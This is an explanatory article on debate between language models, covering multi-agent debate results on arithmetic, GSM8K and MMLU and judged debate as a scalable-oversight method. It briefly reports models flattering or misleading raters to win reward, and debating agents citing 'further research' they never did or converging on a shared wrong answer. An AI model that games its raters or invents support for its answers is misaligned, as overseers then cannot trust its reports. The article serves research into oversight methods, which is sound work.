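# Debate Between Language Models: Accuracy, Cost and Use in Oversight

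## What is debate between language models, and what is it for?

In debate between language models, two or more copies of an AI system exchange arguments about a question before anyone settles on an answer. It takes two main forms. In multi-agent debate, several copies answer the same question, read one another's answers and revise their own over one or more rounds to reach a better final answer. In judged debate, models argue before a separate and usually weaker judge, either a person or another model, who decides which side is right. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, describes the two as serving "two related but distinct purposes". Good results from one form are only weak evidence that the other works.

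### Samples, written reasoning and votes

Multi-agent debate starts from the fact that a language model can give different answers to the same question. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, writes text one token at a time, a token being a short word or part of a longer one. At each step, the model computes a probability for every possible next token. The software running the model can always pick the most likely token, or it can draw one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At zero, the software always picks the most likely token, and higher values increase the chance of picking less likely ones. A different token early on can change the rest of the answer. Each complete answer drawn in this way is called a sample.

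Samples differ most usefully when the model writes out its reasoning. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, showed that models do better on complex problems if they first produce a "chain of thought", a series of intermediate steps. Asked how many cars are in a parking lot that held 3 before 2 more arrived, a model prompted this way writes that there were 3 cars, that 2 more came and that 3 + 2 = 5, and then gives the answer. With only eight worked examples in the prompt, Google's PaLM model got the best score at the time on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math word problems. Developers have since trained models to reason like this unprompted.

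Sampling a model's step-by-step reasoning several times can give better answers than sampling it once. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) sampled many chains of thought for each problem and kept the most common final answer, ignoring the reasoning. This is a majority vote, although the winning answer doesn't need more than half the votes. Researchers call it self-consistency when all the samples come from one model. With 40 samples per problem, PaLM's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 56.5% to 74.4%. The method needs no extra training or second model, and the samples never communicate.

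The gain comes from probability. If each sample independently has a 0.7 probability of being right on some question, then at least two out of three are right with probability 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3, or about 0.78, and this probability approaches 1 as the number of samples grows. The right answer can win even when the model is usually wrong. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the case of a model that is right only 30% of the time but whose mistakes scatter. If the other 70% is spread evenly over ten wrong answers, each appears 7% of the time, so the right answer is still much more common than any of them.

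The same reasoning shows when voting fails. If one wrong answer turns up 40% of the time and the right one 30%, drawing more samples makes the vote more likely to be wrong. *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (2026) states as a proposition that agreement can be both high and wrong only when a single wrong answer has collected the votes. Voting can therefore bring out the answer a model already tends towards, but it cannot correct a mistake that most of the samples share. Multi-agent debate is used in the hope that discussion might correct such mistakes.

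### Agents that revise their answers

Du, Li and colleagues proposed one of the two original versions of debate in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (2023). An agent is a running copy of the model that gives its own answers. One of their sample problems is to calculate 12 + 15 × 21 + 0 − 3 × 27, which equals 246.

In an invented run, three agents might handle it as follows. The first agent multiplies before adding and gets 246. The second works from left to right, ignoring the order of operations, and gets 15,228. The third uses the right method but writes 3 × 27 as 71 instead of 81, and gets 256. A vote over these three answers has no winner. In a debate, each agent then receives the full working of the other two and is asked to update its answer. The second agent sees two solutions that multiply first, and the third sees an 81 where it had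 written 71. If both correct themselves, the second round ends with 246 three times, but this isn't guaranteed, and the first agent could instead abandon its correct answer.

Du and colleagues mostly used three agents and two rounds, because more of either would have cost too much. In some of their examples, every agent began with a wrong answer but the group still finished with the right one, which a vote over the opening answers could not have produced.

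The other original version appeared in the same month, May 2023, and addressed a different problem. Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate*, observed that once a model has settled on an answer, asking it to review its own work rarely produces anything new. They therefore had two models debate and a third act as judge, which stops the debate when it finds a solution and otherwise extracts an answer at the end. In one of their puzzles, a circle rolls once around the outside of another circle with three times its radius, and the task is to find how many times the small circle revolves. Dividing one circumference by the other gives 3, and a model that reasons alone answers 3, checks its work, and answers 3 again. In the debate, the opposing side points out that the small circle also turns once by travelling around the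 large one, and the judge settles on the correct answer, 4.

The design Liang and colleagues tested counts as multi-agent debate even though it has a judge, because the judge is part of the system that produces the answer. Nobody outside the system has to decide whether to believe the result, and they measured how good the final answers were.

*Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (Motger, Oriol and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 141 studies and found no widely accepted definition of multi-agent debate. Some definitions require the agents to reach a common answer, and some include a judge. The review counted a system as multi-agent debate if two or more AI agents worked on the same task and could present opposing arguments over several rounds. This excludes a single model that reviews its own work and systems in which feedback flows in only one direction.

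### Models that argue before a judge

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed judged debate five years earlier, as a way for people to train AI systems on tasks too complicated for a person to assess. People can judge some tasks they cannot do themselves, such as a backflip. But an answer may contain a flaw too subtle for any human reader to notice, and then asking people to rate answers will not help much. In judged debate, a second system looks for the flaw. Two agents answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which agent gave the most true and useful information, and that agent wins while the other loses.

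"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of two agents debating the question "Where should I go on vacation?" One proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The judge leans towards Bali because it sounds warmer. The first agent then objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that expedited passport service takes only two weeks. The judge had thought of neither point and so could not have settled the question alone, but can weigh each one once an agent raises it. The judge also does not need to hear everything about Alaska and Bali, because each agent has a reason to attack the weakest point in the other's case.

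Debate depends on a claim by Irving and colleagues that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They thought experiments would have to establish this, and whether it holds for real judges is still unsettled. Experiments on judged debate usually compare it with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer and no opponent replies. The comparison tests whether having an opponent helps the judge. For example, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran both in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, and let the judge question the consultant.

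### Scalable oversight

The problem that Irving and colleagues were working on is now called scalable oversight. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), a 2016 definition was about making good use of limited human attention. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) moved the emphasis from the supervisor's time to the supervisor's ability, and defined the problem as supervising systems that may outperform us on most of the relevant skills. People also use the term for the proposed methods by which a weaker supervisor can reliably supervise a stronger AI system, such as judged debate.

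Such methods are needed because developers train language models partly on ratings of their answers, given by a person or another model. Training makes the kinds of answer that score highly more common. If the rater cannot tell a correct answer from a persuasive wrong one, training will favour persuasion. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, list flattery, bragging and misleading the user among the behaviours that raters tend to score too highly.

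Bowman and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with medical advice. A model may have absorbed more medical research than any one doctor, but also much that is outdated or debunked. They ask whether a group of people with no medical training could get only sound advice from the model, without asking a doctor or looking anything up. Researchers can study this kind of problem today, before models surpass everyone. They pick a task on which the model is better than the participants but worse than experts, let the participants use the model as best they can, and bring in the experts only at the end to check how the participants did.

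Debate is still at the research stage. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (October 2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols of this kind in production.

### Better answers and better checking

Multi-agent debate is therefore meant to improve answer quality, which is how often a system's final answer is correct, while judged debate is meant to improve verification, which is telling whether a given answer is correct. Improving answer quality does not necessarily improve verification, as an invented case shows.

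Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly, and adding a round of debate among several copies raises this to 80. A supervisor who does not know the right answers reads each final answer and accepts or rejects it. With or without the debate, the supervisor rejects 30% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones. The number of wrong answers the supervisor accepts falls from 21 to 14, but this benefit comes entirely from the model making fewer mistakes. The supervisor is no better at telling which answers are wrong, and catches 6 of the remaining 20.

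Now suppose instead that the model still gets 70 answers right, but reading a debate about each answer lets the supervisor reject 80% of the wrong ones. The supervisor rejects 24 of the 30 wrong answers, and 6 get through. Fewer errors get through than in the first case, even though the model has not improved.

The distinction matters for how researchers measure results. A supervisor who accepts every answer unread would be right 70 times out of 100 before the debate stage and 80 times after it, which would look like better judgment even though the supervisor exercised none. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) avoids this problem by testing whether a weak judge correctly labels a stronger model's answers as right or wrong, with equal weight given to the judge's performance on right answers and on wrong ones. Kenton and colleagues likewise track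 the accuracy of a model's answers separately from the judge's ability to tell good answers from bad.

Multi-agent debate can even make checking harder. When three independent samples disagree, the disagreement is a warning. Du and colleagues found that their agents almost always converged on one answer by the end of the debate. If that answer is wrong, a supervisor who sees only the final round does not see that warning.

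Debate can serve both aims in training, where a more reliable judge gives more reliable ratings, which may produce a better model. Whether debate achieves either aim is an empirical question, and most of the dispute concerns three narrower questions. Does discussion add accuracy beyond what a majority vote would give with the same amount of computation? Is it worth the extra computation to have every agent read every other agent's answer, an arrangement that Motger and colleagues found the field had adopted "by convention rather than systematic comparison"? And does debate help a supervisor check an answer that the supervisor could not have produced?

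## How does the LLM-Debate protocol work, and what did its first tests find?

The protocol of Du and colleagues, often called LLM-Debate, specifies what each agent reads and when. It needs only a model that takes in text and returns text, with no retraining or access to the model's internals, so it works as well with a commercial chatbot as with a downloadable model.

### The procedure

The code that Du and colleagues released fills in details that their paper leaves open. It runs as follows:

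1. A program opens a separate conversation with each agent and sends every agent the same question. Each agent writes out its reasoning and an answer without seeing the others.
2. The program collects the latest answers, reasoning included. It sends each agent a message containing the answers of all the other agents and a request for an updated answer.
3. Each agent replies in its own conversation.
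4. The program repeats steps 2 and 3 for a number of rounds set in advance.
5. The program extracts the answer from each agent's last message and returns the most common one.

The code calls the agents one after another but shows each agent only the answers from the previous round, so the agent that replies last has no advantage. In a tie, the code keeps the tied answer that comes first in its list, so if two agents still disagree at the end, the first agent's answer stands.

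The initial, independent answers count as round one, so a "two-round" debate, the setting used for most of the results, includes only one revision.

The program adds each new message to the end of an agent's context, the text that the model reads before it writes, and deletes nothing. When an agent writes its third answer, it can see the question, its own first two answers, and the first two answers of every other agent. This lets an agent return to an earlier argument, but Du and colleagues found that the models of the time struggled to take in all the text as debates got longer.

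The wording of the request in step 2 affects how long agents disagree. Du and colleagues compared two versions. The short-debate prompt instructs an agent to base its update on the other agents' opinions. The long-debate prompt presents those opinions as additional advice, so agents give up their own answers less readily. On GSM8K's math problems, GPT-3.5 agents reached 96.1% consensus after three rounds with the short-debate prompt and 92.3% with the long-debate prompt. For GPT-4, the figures were 99.7% and 97.0%. Agents given the long-debate prompt took longer to converge, but their final answers were more often correct. Paraphrasing the prompts, by contrast, changed accuracy by only about two points on the three tasks where Du and colleagues tried it.

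### A debate about a treasure chest

Du and colleagues illustrate the procedure with two agents debating an arithmetic problem over three rounds. The problem asks for the total number of gems in a chest that holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. There are 175 − 35 = 140 rubies and 2 × 140 = 280 emeralds, so the total is 175 + 140 + 280 = 595.

The second agent gets 595 at once and never changes its answer. The first agent calls the number of rubies *x* and writes the number of emeralds as 2(*x* − 35), which subtracts the 35 in the wrong place and gives a total of 3*x* + 105. It doesn't notice that the problem gives enough information to find *x*, so it tries a few values, settles on 40 and answers 225.

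In round two, the first agent reads the other agent's solution. It now correctly calculates that there are 140 rubies and identifies the odd treatment of the emeralds as the source of the 225. But it then repeats a version of the same mistake, counting 2 × 140 − 35 = 245 emeralds, and arrives at 560. In round three, it writes that it agrees with the other agent and answers 595.

It is unclear from the transcript whether the agent was persuaded by the argument or just accepted the other agent's answer. When it changed its answer from 225 to 560, it corrected part of its working, since it now had the right number of rubies. When it changed from 560 to 595, it calculated nothing and never explained what was wrong with 245 emeralds. If it just accepted the other answer, that did no harm here, because the agent that kept its answer happened to be right.

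### Why the agents end up agreeing

The protocol doesn't require the agents to agree, but they usually do. Du and colleagues measured consensus of about 89% at the end of debates on arithmetic, GSM8K and MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions from many subjects. Consensus was 96% on a chess task.

The researchers suspected that training on human ratings had made the models "agreeable". To test this, they compared a small Llama model without such training to a chat version that had it. Copies of the chat version agreed more often after debate on both GSM8K (62.7% against 51.3%) and MMLU (100% against 74.3%), but they answered only 47.7% of the MMLU questions correctly.

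Agents agreed most easily when the model was unsure. When asked where the computer scientist Tomás Lozano-Pérez was born, one agent answered Spain and the other Cuba. After one exchange both answered Cuba, and both credited "further research" that neither could have done. When many copies of the model gave the same answer from the start, it was very hard to persuade an agent to change it. Du and colleagues therefore suggested that how easily a model is persuaded might be a way to measure its confidence. Asking an agent directly how confident it was was less useful, because it reported high confidence in every answer.

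More recently, *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) separated the effect of discussion from that of thinking again by comparing debating agents with the same agents revising alone, using models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. On questions where three agents began split two to one, debate produced unanimity 2.1 to 2.7 times as often as revising alone. The agents usually settled on the initial majority answer (76% of the time for Qwen, 73% for Llama and 83% for Gemma). When that majority was wrong, debate ended with all three agents on the majority's wrong answer 76% of the time for both Qwen and Llama, compared with 54% and 43% without communication.

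### The first experiments

Du and colleagues ran their main tests on a March 2023 version of GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT, with three agents and two rounds. Three tasks tested reasoning:

- arithmetic expressions with six random numbers below 30;
- GSM8K problems;
- choosing White's fourteenth move in games between chess grandmasters, which the chess program Stockfish then scored.

The other three tested factual accuracy:

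- writing short biographies of computer scientists;
- MMLU questions;
- naming a legal square for a given chess piece to move to.

They compared debate with a single answer, a single agent that reviewed its own answer once, and a majority vote. The table gives the results from the 2024 version of their paper. All figures are percentages except the Stockfish scores, and higher is better for all of them.

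| Task | Single answer | Self-review | Majority vote | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 67.0 ± 4.7 | 72.1 ± 4.5 | 75.0 ± 3.9 | 81.8 ± 2.3 |
| GSM8K | 77.0 ± 4.2 | 75.0 ± 4.3 | 81.0 ± 3.9 | 85.0 ± 3.5 |
| Chess move quality | 91.4 ± 10.6 | 102.1 ± 11.9 | 105.2 ± 5.9 | 122.9 ± 7.6 |
| Biographies | 66.0 ± 2.2 | 68.3 ± 2.9 | none | 73.8 ± 2.3 |
| MMLU | 63.9 ± 4.8 | 57.7 ± 5.0 | 67.0 ± 4.7 | 71.1 ± 4.6 |
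| Chess move legality | 29.3 ± 2.6 | 38.8 ± 2.9 | 36.0 ± 2.8 | 45.2 ± 2.9 |

Debate has the best score in every row, but the size of its lead over the vote depends on the version of the paper. In the preprint that Du and colleagues posted in May 2023, the vote scores 69.0% on arithmetic, almost 13 points behind debate. In the 2024 version it scores 75.0%, about 7 points behind. The preprint's table of factual tasks had no vote, so readers could not tell whether discussion had helped there or several answers were just better than one. The 2024 version adds a vote for MMLU and chess legality, but not for biographies, because there is no obvious way to take a vote over free text.

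Du and colleagues report using only 100 questions for most tasks and 300 games for chess move quality. The ± figures are standard errors, which indicate how much a score might change with a different sample of questions. If two scores are independent, the standard error of their difference is the square root of the sum of their squared errors. On GSM8K, debate leads the vote by 4 points with a standard error of √(3.5² + 3.9²), or about 5.2, which is weak evidence that debate is better. By the usual threshold of about two standard errors, debate clearly beats the vote on only one of the five tasks with a vote score, chess legality, where it leads by 9.2 points with a standard error of 4.0.

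Even the arithmetic result, a lead of 6.8 points with a standard error of 4.5, may be less certain than it appears. A score of 81.8% on 100 problems would have a standard error of about 3.9, but the table lists 2.3. Either the run used more problems than the appendix states or the listed error is too small.

It is more likely than not that debate gives these models a small real advantage, though no single comparison on mathematics establishes it. All the methods answered the same questions, so a question-by-question comparison might detect a difference that these separate averages hide. Du and colleagues also tested three different sets of GSM8K problems, and debate beat the vote on all of them, by 4, 5 and 8 points. Pooling the three gives 83.3% for debate and 77.7% for the vote, a lead of 5.7 points with an error of about 3.2. Debate also came out ahead with GPT-4 (88% against 84% on MMLU,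 and 56% against 45% on MATH, a set of competition problems) and with the small Llama chat model on all three tasks they tried. Larger studies have since tested debate against voting directly.

The biography score has a different weakness. It penalizes an invented fact only if that fact contradicts something on a list of true facts about the person. GPT-3.5 judged whether each biography was consistent with each fact on the list, and a human check of 100 of these judgments found 93 correct. In one published example, the biography after the debate still contains an agent's false statement that the computer scientist David S. Johnson won the 2013 Turing Award.

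The methods also used different amounts of computation. On an arithmetic problem, debate produced 548 tokens on average, against 96 for a single answer, so it would be surprising if debate did no better. The vote is the fairer comparison because, in the 2024 version, it used six answers to match three agents each writing twice, and produced 564 tokens. These counts still leave out the text that debating agents have to read.

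### More agents and more rounds

On arithmetic, accuracy rose steadily as Du and colleagues added agents or rounds. As its answers improved over four rounds, the model also became more certain of its wording, and their measure of uncertainty fell from 0.280 to 0.203.

A larger test in the appendix to Du and colleagues' paper suggests that extra agents do not help on every task. It compared a two-round debate among ten agents with a vote over 50 independent answers. Debate scored 4 points higher on each task: 96% to 92% on arithmetic, 89% to 85% on GSM8K and 71% to 67% on MMLU. On arithmetic, both methods did much better than their smaller versions, and the 50-answer vote beat the original three-agent debate by 10 points. On MMLU, neither method improved, since three-agent debate had already scored 71% and a six-answer vote 67%. This is probably because copies of a model make different arithmetic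 mistakes but share the same gaps in knowledge.

### From all wrong to right

Du and colleagues claim that debate can lead agents to a correct answer that none of them started with. In one of several arithmetic examples, three agents were asked for 8 + 14 × 15 + 20 − 3 × 26. They first answered 236, −214 and 210, but all ended on the correct answer, 160.

This happened, for example, with the expression 23 + 19 × 22 + 22 − 7 × 9, which equals 400. Both agents multiply correctly, getting 418 and 63. The first then writes the correct sum, 23 + 418 + 22 − 63, but gives the total as 460. The second subtracts 63 from 22 too early, then uses the 22 again and gets 422. In the next round, the first agent accurately describes the second's mistake and recalculates, and both reach 400 by combining correct steps already present in their opening answers.

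Another case is weaker evidence that discussion helps. Asked for 29 + 28 × 15 + 8 − 2 × 27, which equals 403, the two agents first answered 441 and 447, each giving its answer before doing any working. Each then worked correctly to 395, but instead of adding the remaining 8, it repeated the answer it had already given. In the second round both did the working first and got 403. Neither mentioned the other's error, so a second attempt without discussion might have been enough to correct them.

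Du and colleagues ran two further tests. In the first, several agents reviewed their own answers without seeing anyone else's and then voted. This method scored 76% on arithmetic, 80% on GSM8K and 65% on MMLU, between 4 and 6 points below debate on each. In the second, agents saw only the other agents' final answers, without the reasoning. Accuracy fell from 81.8% to 77.5% on arithmetic and from 71.1% to 63.0% on MMLU, where it was no better than a single agent's. Both results suggest that agents benefit from one another's reasoning, although most of these differences are within about one standard error.

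The paper does not give the number of debates that went from all wrong to right, and debates can also move from a right answer to a wrong one. In one GSM8K problem, five workers have an order for 400 toys and finish their ten-hour shift 20 short. Two of them make 6 toys an hour and two make 4, so the fifth must have made the remaining 180, or 18 an hour. Two agents opened with 22 and 2. In the second round one of them reached 18, partly by luck, and in the third it abandoned 18 for 3.6. In another problem both agents left 60 items out of a total, got 120 instead of 180, and agreed with each other in the remaining rounds.

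Li, Liu and Yuen (2026), in *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate*, tested the standard protocol on fourteen newer models, using three copies of one model and three revisions per debate. They ran 6,925 debates over questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Compared with keeping each group's opening majority answer, debate gained 804 correct answers and lost 251, so corrections were about three times as common as losses. The balance varied by model, however. In an additional run on 200 questions with GLM-4.6, debate corrected 5 wrong majorities and lost 6 right ones. These counts do not quite test the original claim, since a group with a wrong majority may still have had one agent with the right answer.

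### The same protocol on later models

GSM8K was a hard test for the ChatGPT of early 2023, but newer models already solve nearly every problem, which leaves debate little to correct. In *Detection Without Correction*, Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade (2026) reran the protocol with its original prompts, three agents and five rounds, using OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, both from 2025. Accuracy on GSM8K stayed within 0.7 points of its first-round level.

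Harder tests gave mixed results. On 60 problems from the AIME, a mathematics competition for high-school students, debate raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 36.7% to 45.2%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 68.6% to 74.1%, while GPT-4.1 stayed at 66.4%. On the harder problems in MATH, four models changed by less than 2 points. A very small Llama model fell from 42% to 33% on GSM8K. Nilayam and colleagues ran the models at temperature 0, at which copies of a model tend to give nearly the same opening answer. The copies therefore had less to disagree about than the agents in the original experiments, so the flat results may understate how well the protocol works when opening answers vary.

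## What happens when debaters get different roles, models or voting rules?

In LLM-Debate, copies of one model all play the same role, and a simple vote decides the answer. Researchers have varied each of these choices. Of the 151 debate designs that Motger and colleagues found in 141 studies, 38.4% include a judge and 27.8% mix different models. Among the 97 designs that specify how the group chooses an answer, 46.4% use a majority vote, 20.6% require consensus and 5.2% weight the votes. Designers often change several things at once, so a better score doesn't show which change helped. For example, a team with a stronger model may score higher even if the discussion contributes nothing.

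### Telling one debater to disagree

Copies of a model tend to agree with one another, so Liang and colleagues instructed one of them to disagree. The affirmative debater answers first, and the negative debater must then object and give its own answer and reasons. A third model, the judge, decides the final answer and can end the debate before the three-round limit.

Liang and colleagues tested debate on questions whose obvious answer is wrong, where an objection is most useful. One question asks for Alice's average speed when she walks up a hill at 1 m/s and down it at 3 m/s. The affirmative debater averages the two speeds and gets 2 m/s. The negative debater points out that average speed is total distance divided by total time. If the hill is *d* metres long, that gives 2*d* / (*d* + *d*/3), or 1.5 m/s. On 200 such puzzles, debate raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 26.0% to 37.0%. Self-consistency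 reached 29.5%, which is 15 fewer correct answers than debate.

Liang and colleagues varied how much debaters were told to disagree on a translation task, using four instructions that ranged from full consensus to disagreement on every point. Some disagreement was necessary for good results. Debaters told to disagree on every point did so 98.8% of the time, but they did not produce the best translations. The researchers suspected that such debates become more about winning than finding the answer.

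The right amount of disagreement also depends on the questions. In *Should we be going MAD?*, Smit, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2023) tested the same design with GPT-3.5 on seven datasets, including medical exams. On average, its final answers were less accurate than the first debater's opening answers, because the second debater contradicted correct answers too. They then told the second debater to agree a given percentage of the time. On 376 medical exam questions, raising that percentage improved accuracy by about 15%. On a larger medical exam, setting it to 90% moved the design from the worst to the best of those they compared. On Liang and colleagues' puzzles, raising the percentage reduced accuracy.

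The accuracy of the first answer probably explains the difference. GPT-3.5 alone solved 26% of the puzzles, so an automatic objection was right about three times in four. On the larger medical exam, a single agent was right about 60% of the time, so most automatic objections were wrong. Smit and colleagues found that the best setting carried over to GPT-4 but not to Mixtral 8x7B.

Without such tuning, opposed roles have done badly on general tests. In *M3MAD-Bench*, Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) tested them with five models on seven text datasets covering knowledge, mathematics, medicine and science. For every model, debate with opposed roles scored lower on average than a single direct answer, by 1.7 to 12.9 points. LLM-Debate, which doesn't assign sides to its agents, beat the single answer for all five models.

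The judge's model seems to matter less than the debaters'. With GPT-3.5 in all three roles, human translators rated the debate's translations 3.69 out of 5. The rating fell to 3.47 when the weaker Vicuna-13B replaced only the judge, and to 3.25 when it replaced only the two debaters. Liang and colleagues also had GPT-4 judge debates between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. It chose GPT-4's translation 136 times to 52 when GPT-4 was the negative debater, and 120 times to 77 when GPT-4 was the affirmative. They interpreted this as the judge favouring its own model, but GPT-4 may simply have translated better.

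### Mixing models and weighting their votes

Copies of one model share the same gaps in knowledge, which a different model might fill. *ReConcile* (Chen, Saha and Bansal, 2023) therefore combines OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude 2. Each model gives an answer, an explanation and a confidence score from 0 to 1, then reads the same from the other two before revising. Its prompt also includes examples of human explanations that led the other models to correct a mistake, to show it what kind of argument persuades each of them. The discussion ends when all three agree or after three rounds.

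A weighted vote then decides the answer. Models tend to report high confidence in everything, so Chen and colleagues convert the scores into weights that are further apart. A stated confidence of 1 counts as a full vote, 0.9 or more as 0.8 of a vote, 0.8 or more as 0.5, above 0.6 as 0.3, and anything lower as 0.1. Suppose two agents answer "yes" with confidence 0.7 and one answers "no" with confidence 0.9. "Yes" wins a majority vote, and also wins by 1.4 to 0.9 if the raw scores are added. With the adjusted weights, "no" wins by 0.8 to 0.6.

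On 100 questions from StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that take several unstated steps to answer, ReConcile scored 79.0%. The best LLM-Debate team, three copies of Claude 2, scored 71.3%. The results by round help to separate the effect of the team from that of the discussion:

| StrategyQA accuracy (%) | ChatGPT | Bard | Claude 2 | Team vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before discussion | 71.0 | 71.7 | 73.7 | 74.3 |
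| After one round | 71.3 | 77.7 | 75.3 | 77.0 |
| After two rounds | 76.7 | 77.3 | 77.7 | 79.0 |
| After three rounds | 77.0 | 76.7 | 77.0 | 78.7 |

Before any discussion, pooling the three models' answers was only 0.6 points better than using Claude 2 alone. Two rounds of discussion then added 4.7 points, and each model improved. Three copies of ChatGPT following the same procedure scored only 72.2%, which suggests that discussion helped because the models were different. But ChatGPT started 2.7 points behind Claude 2, so the lower score may partly reflect a weaker team. Three copies of Claude 2 following the full procedure would be a better comparison.

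The worked examples also gave ReConcile an advantage, because Chen and colleagues needed to know the right answers to choose the examples. Without them, ReConcile scored 74.5%, about the same as a vote over nine ChatGPT answers (74.7%). A test of reasoning about dates is stronger evidence for mixing models, because it didn't use worked examples. On the full test set, ReConcile scored 84.5%, compared with 77.9% for Claude 2 alone and 69.3% and 52.8% for the other two members alone.

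Adding a much stronger model to a team makes the gain from mixing models look larger than it is. A ReConcile team that included GPT-4 scored 87.7% on StrategyQA, 12.1 points above GPT-4 alone. But three copies of GPT-4 using LLM-Debate reached 83.7%. That leaves about 4 points for the mix of models and ReConcile's other changes combined, and with 100 questions, a difference that small could be due to chance.

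Confidence scores contributed less than the mix of models. Removing the scores from both the discussion and the vote lowered accuracy from 79.0% to 77.7%. Taking the most confident agent's answer gave 74.7%, compared with 77.1% for an ordinary majority vote. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) combined more varied opening answers with better-calibrated confidence scores, and beat both plain debate and majority vote on six benchmarks.

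Mixed teams do not usually beat a team made up of copies of the best model. Li and colleagues compared the two using small models and three debate methods on text and image questions. The mixed team did better in one of six comparisons, tied in one and did worse in four. For LLM-Debate on text, the mixed team and the best same-model team both scored 72.9%, while the worst same-model team scored 63.6%. Mixing therefore helped mainly by reducing the risk of picking a weak model. These teams did not use ReConcile's confidence scores or worked examples, so the result doesn't rule out a benefit from the full procedure.

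Another way to get variety is to give copies of one model different reasoning methods. Li and colleagues had one agent reason step by step, another first consider the general principle, and a third write a program. On text questions, this design scored lower on average than a single direct answer for all five models. They used a different set of methods for questions with images, and there the design had the highest average of any approach for all five models tested, although for some the lead was only a fraction of a point. They suggest that an image offers more complementary information for agents to combine.

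### Consensus or a vote

The rule for ending a debate can also change the answer. In *Voting or Consensus?*, Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025) compared seven rules using three copies of the same Llama 3 model, each with a different expert persona. Under the three consensus rules, the agents refine a shared answer until more than half, more than two-thirds or all of them agree. Under the four voting rules, they discuss for three rounds and then vote on their separate answers, with another round if there is a tie.

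With the 8-billion-parameter model, consensus was 2.8 points better on average across three knowledge tests, and voting was 13.2 points better across three reasoning tests. Kaesberg and colleagues suggest that consensus catches factual errors because several agents check the same statement, while voting keeps several lines of reasoning open. The individual tests and the results for the larger 70-billion-parameter model make the pattern less clear. The scores below are averages for each type of rule, in percent:

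| Test | Voting (8B) | Consensus (8B) | Voting (70B) | Consensus (70B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge) | 51.7 | 54.0 | 73.8 | 72.7 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 31.1 | 36.0 | 54.6 | 57.2 |
| GPQA (knowledge) | 29.7 | 31.0 | 44.6 | 45.2 |
| SQuAD 2.0 (reasoning) | 56.7 | 43.6 | 69.9 | 56.4 |
| StrategyQA (reasoning) | 58.6 | 58.4 | 80.5 | 79.5 |
| MuSR (reasoning) | 54.8 | 28.4 | 59.6 | 60.9 |

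The voting averages exclude approval voting, in which agents can endorse any number of answers. The agents endorsed so many that 59% of debates ended without a decision.

The evidence that voting suits reasoning in general is weak. With the smaller model, most of voting's advantage on reasoning came from MuSR, a set of long murder mysteries on which that model failed to follow the instructions in the consensus debates. The larger model followed them, and the 26-point gap disappeared. Across all six tests, with the larger model, consensus was ahead by only 0.7 points on knowledge and voting by 4.4 on reasoning. The 4.4-point lead comes almost entirely from SQuAD 2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer in the passage. On that test, with the smaller model, voting did better on the answerable questions and consensus on the unanswerable ones.

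Consensus debates were also shorter than voting debates, averaging 1.42 rounds compared with 3.38, so the comparison partly measures the effect of extra discussion. With the larger model, debate under any rule seldom beat a single agent reasoning step by step. On MMLU-Pro and MuSR, none of the seven rules matched the single agent.

A better voting rule can only help if someone in the debate has found the right answer. Li and colleagues examined 100 failed debates and attributed 17 to a final step that missed a correct answer already in the discussion, and 65 to agents reinforcing one another's wrong assumptions.

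### More agents or more rounds

Adding agents has helped slightly more often than adding rounds. Kaesberg and colleagues tested one to ten agents and one to ten rounds on StrategyQA, holding the other number at three. Accuracy rose slightly with more agents and fell slightly with more rounds, apart from an unexplained jump at round ten. Li and colleagues found a similar pattern with LLM-Debate. Going from two agents to six raised a small Llama model's accuracy on MATH from 53.4% to 56.6%, a difference of about one standard error with 500 questions, but four agents did no better than two. Extra rounds left accuracy roughly flat.

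Adding debaters can lower the quality of the results if the model can't keep track of a longer discussion. In Liang and colleagues' translation debates, the human rating fell from 3.69 with two debaters to 3.58 with three and 3.49 with four. The debaters forgot one another's views, and the judge had more trouble extracting an answer.

Extra agents also add little if they don't contribute ideas of their own. In Kaesberg and colleagues' standard setup, the agents spoke in turn, and later speakers often just polished the first agent's draft. Having each agent write its own draft first raised accuracy on StrategyQA by 3.3 points on average. A stricter version, in which agents drafted separately and then saw only the solutions from the previous round, raised it by 7.4 points under the voting rules. LLM-Debate already works much the same way. Telling agents to be more critical had no reliable effect,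 and letting them share reasoning but not answers lowered accuracy by 6.4 points.

### Training agents to debate

All of these changes leave the model itself unchanged, but training can change how agents answer and respond to one another. *ACC-Collab* (2024) trains two agents together: an actor, which gives the answers, and a critic, which comments on them. On average, a trained actor with an untrained critic was more accurate than an untrained actor with a trained critic, and pairing the trained actor with a trained critic improved its performance further.

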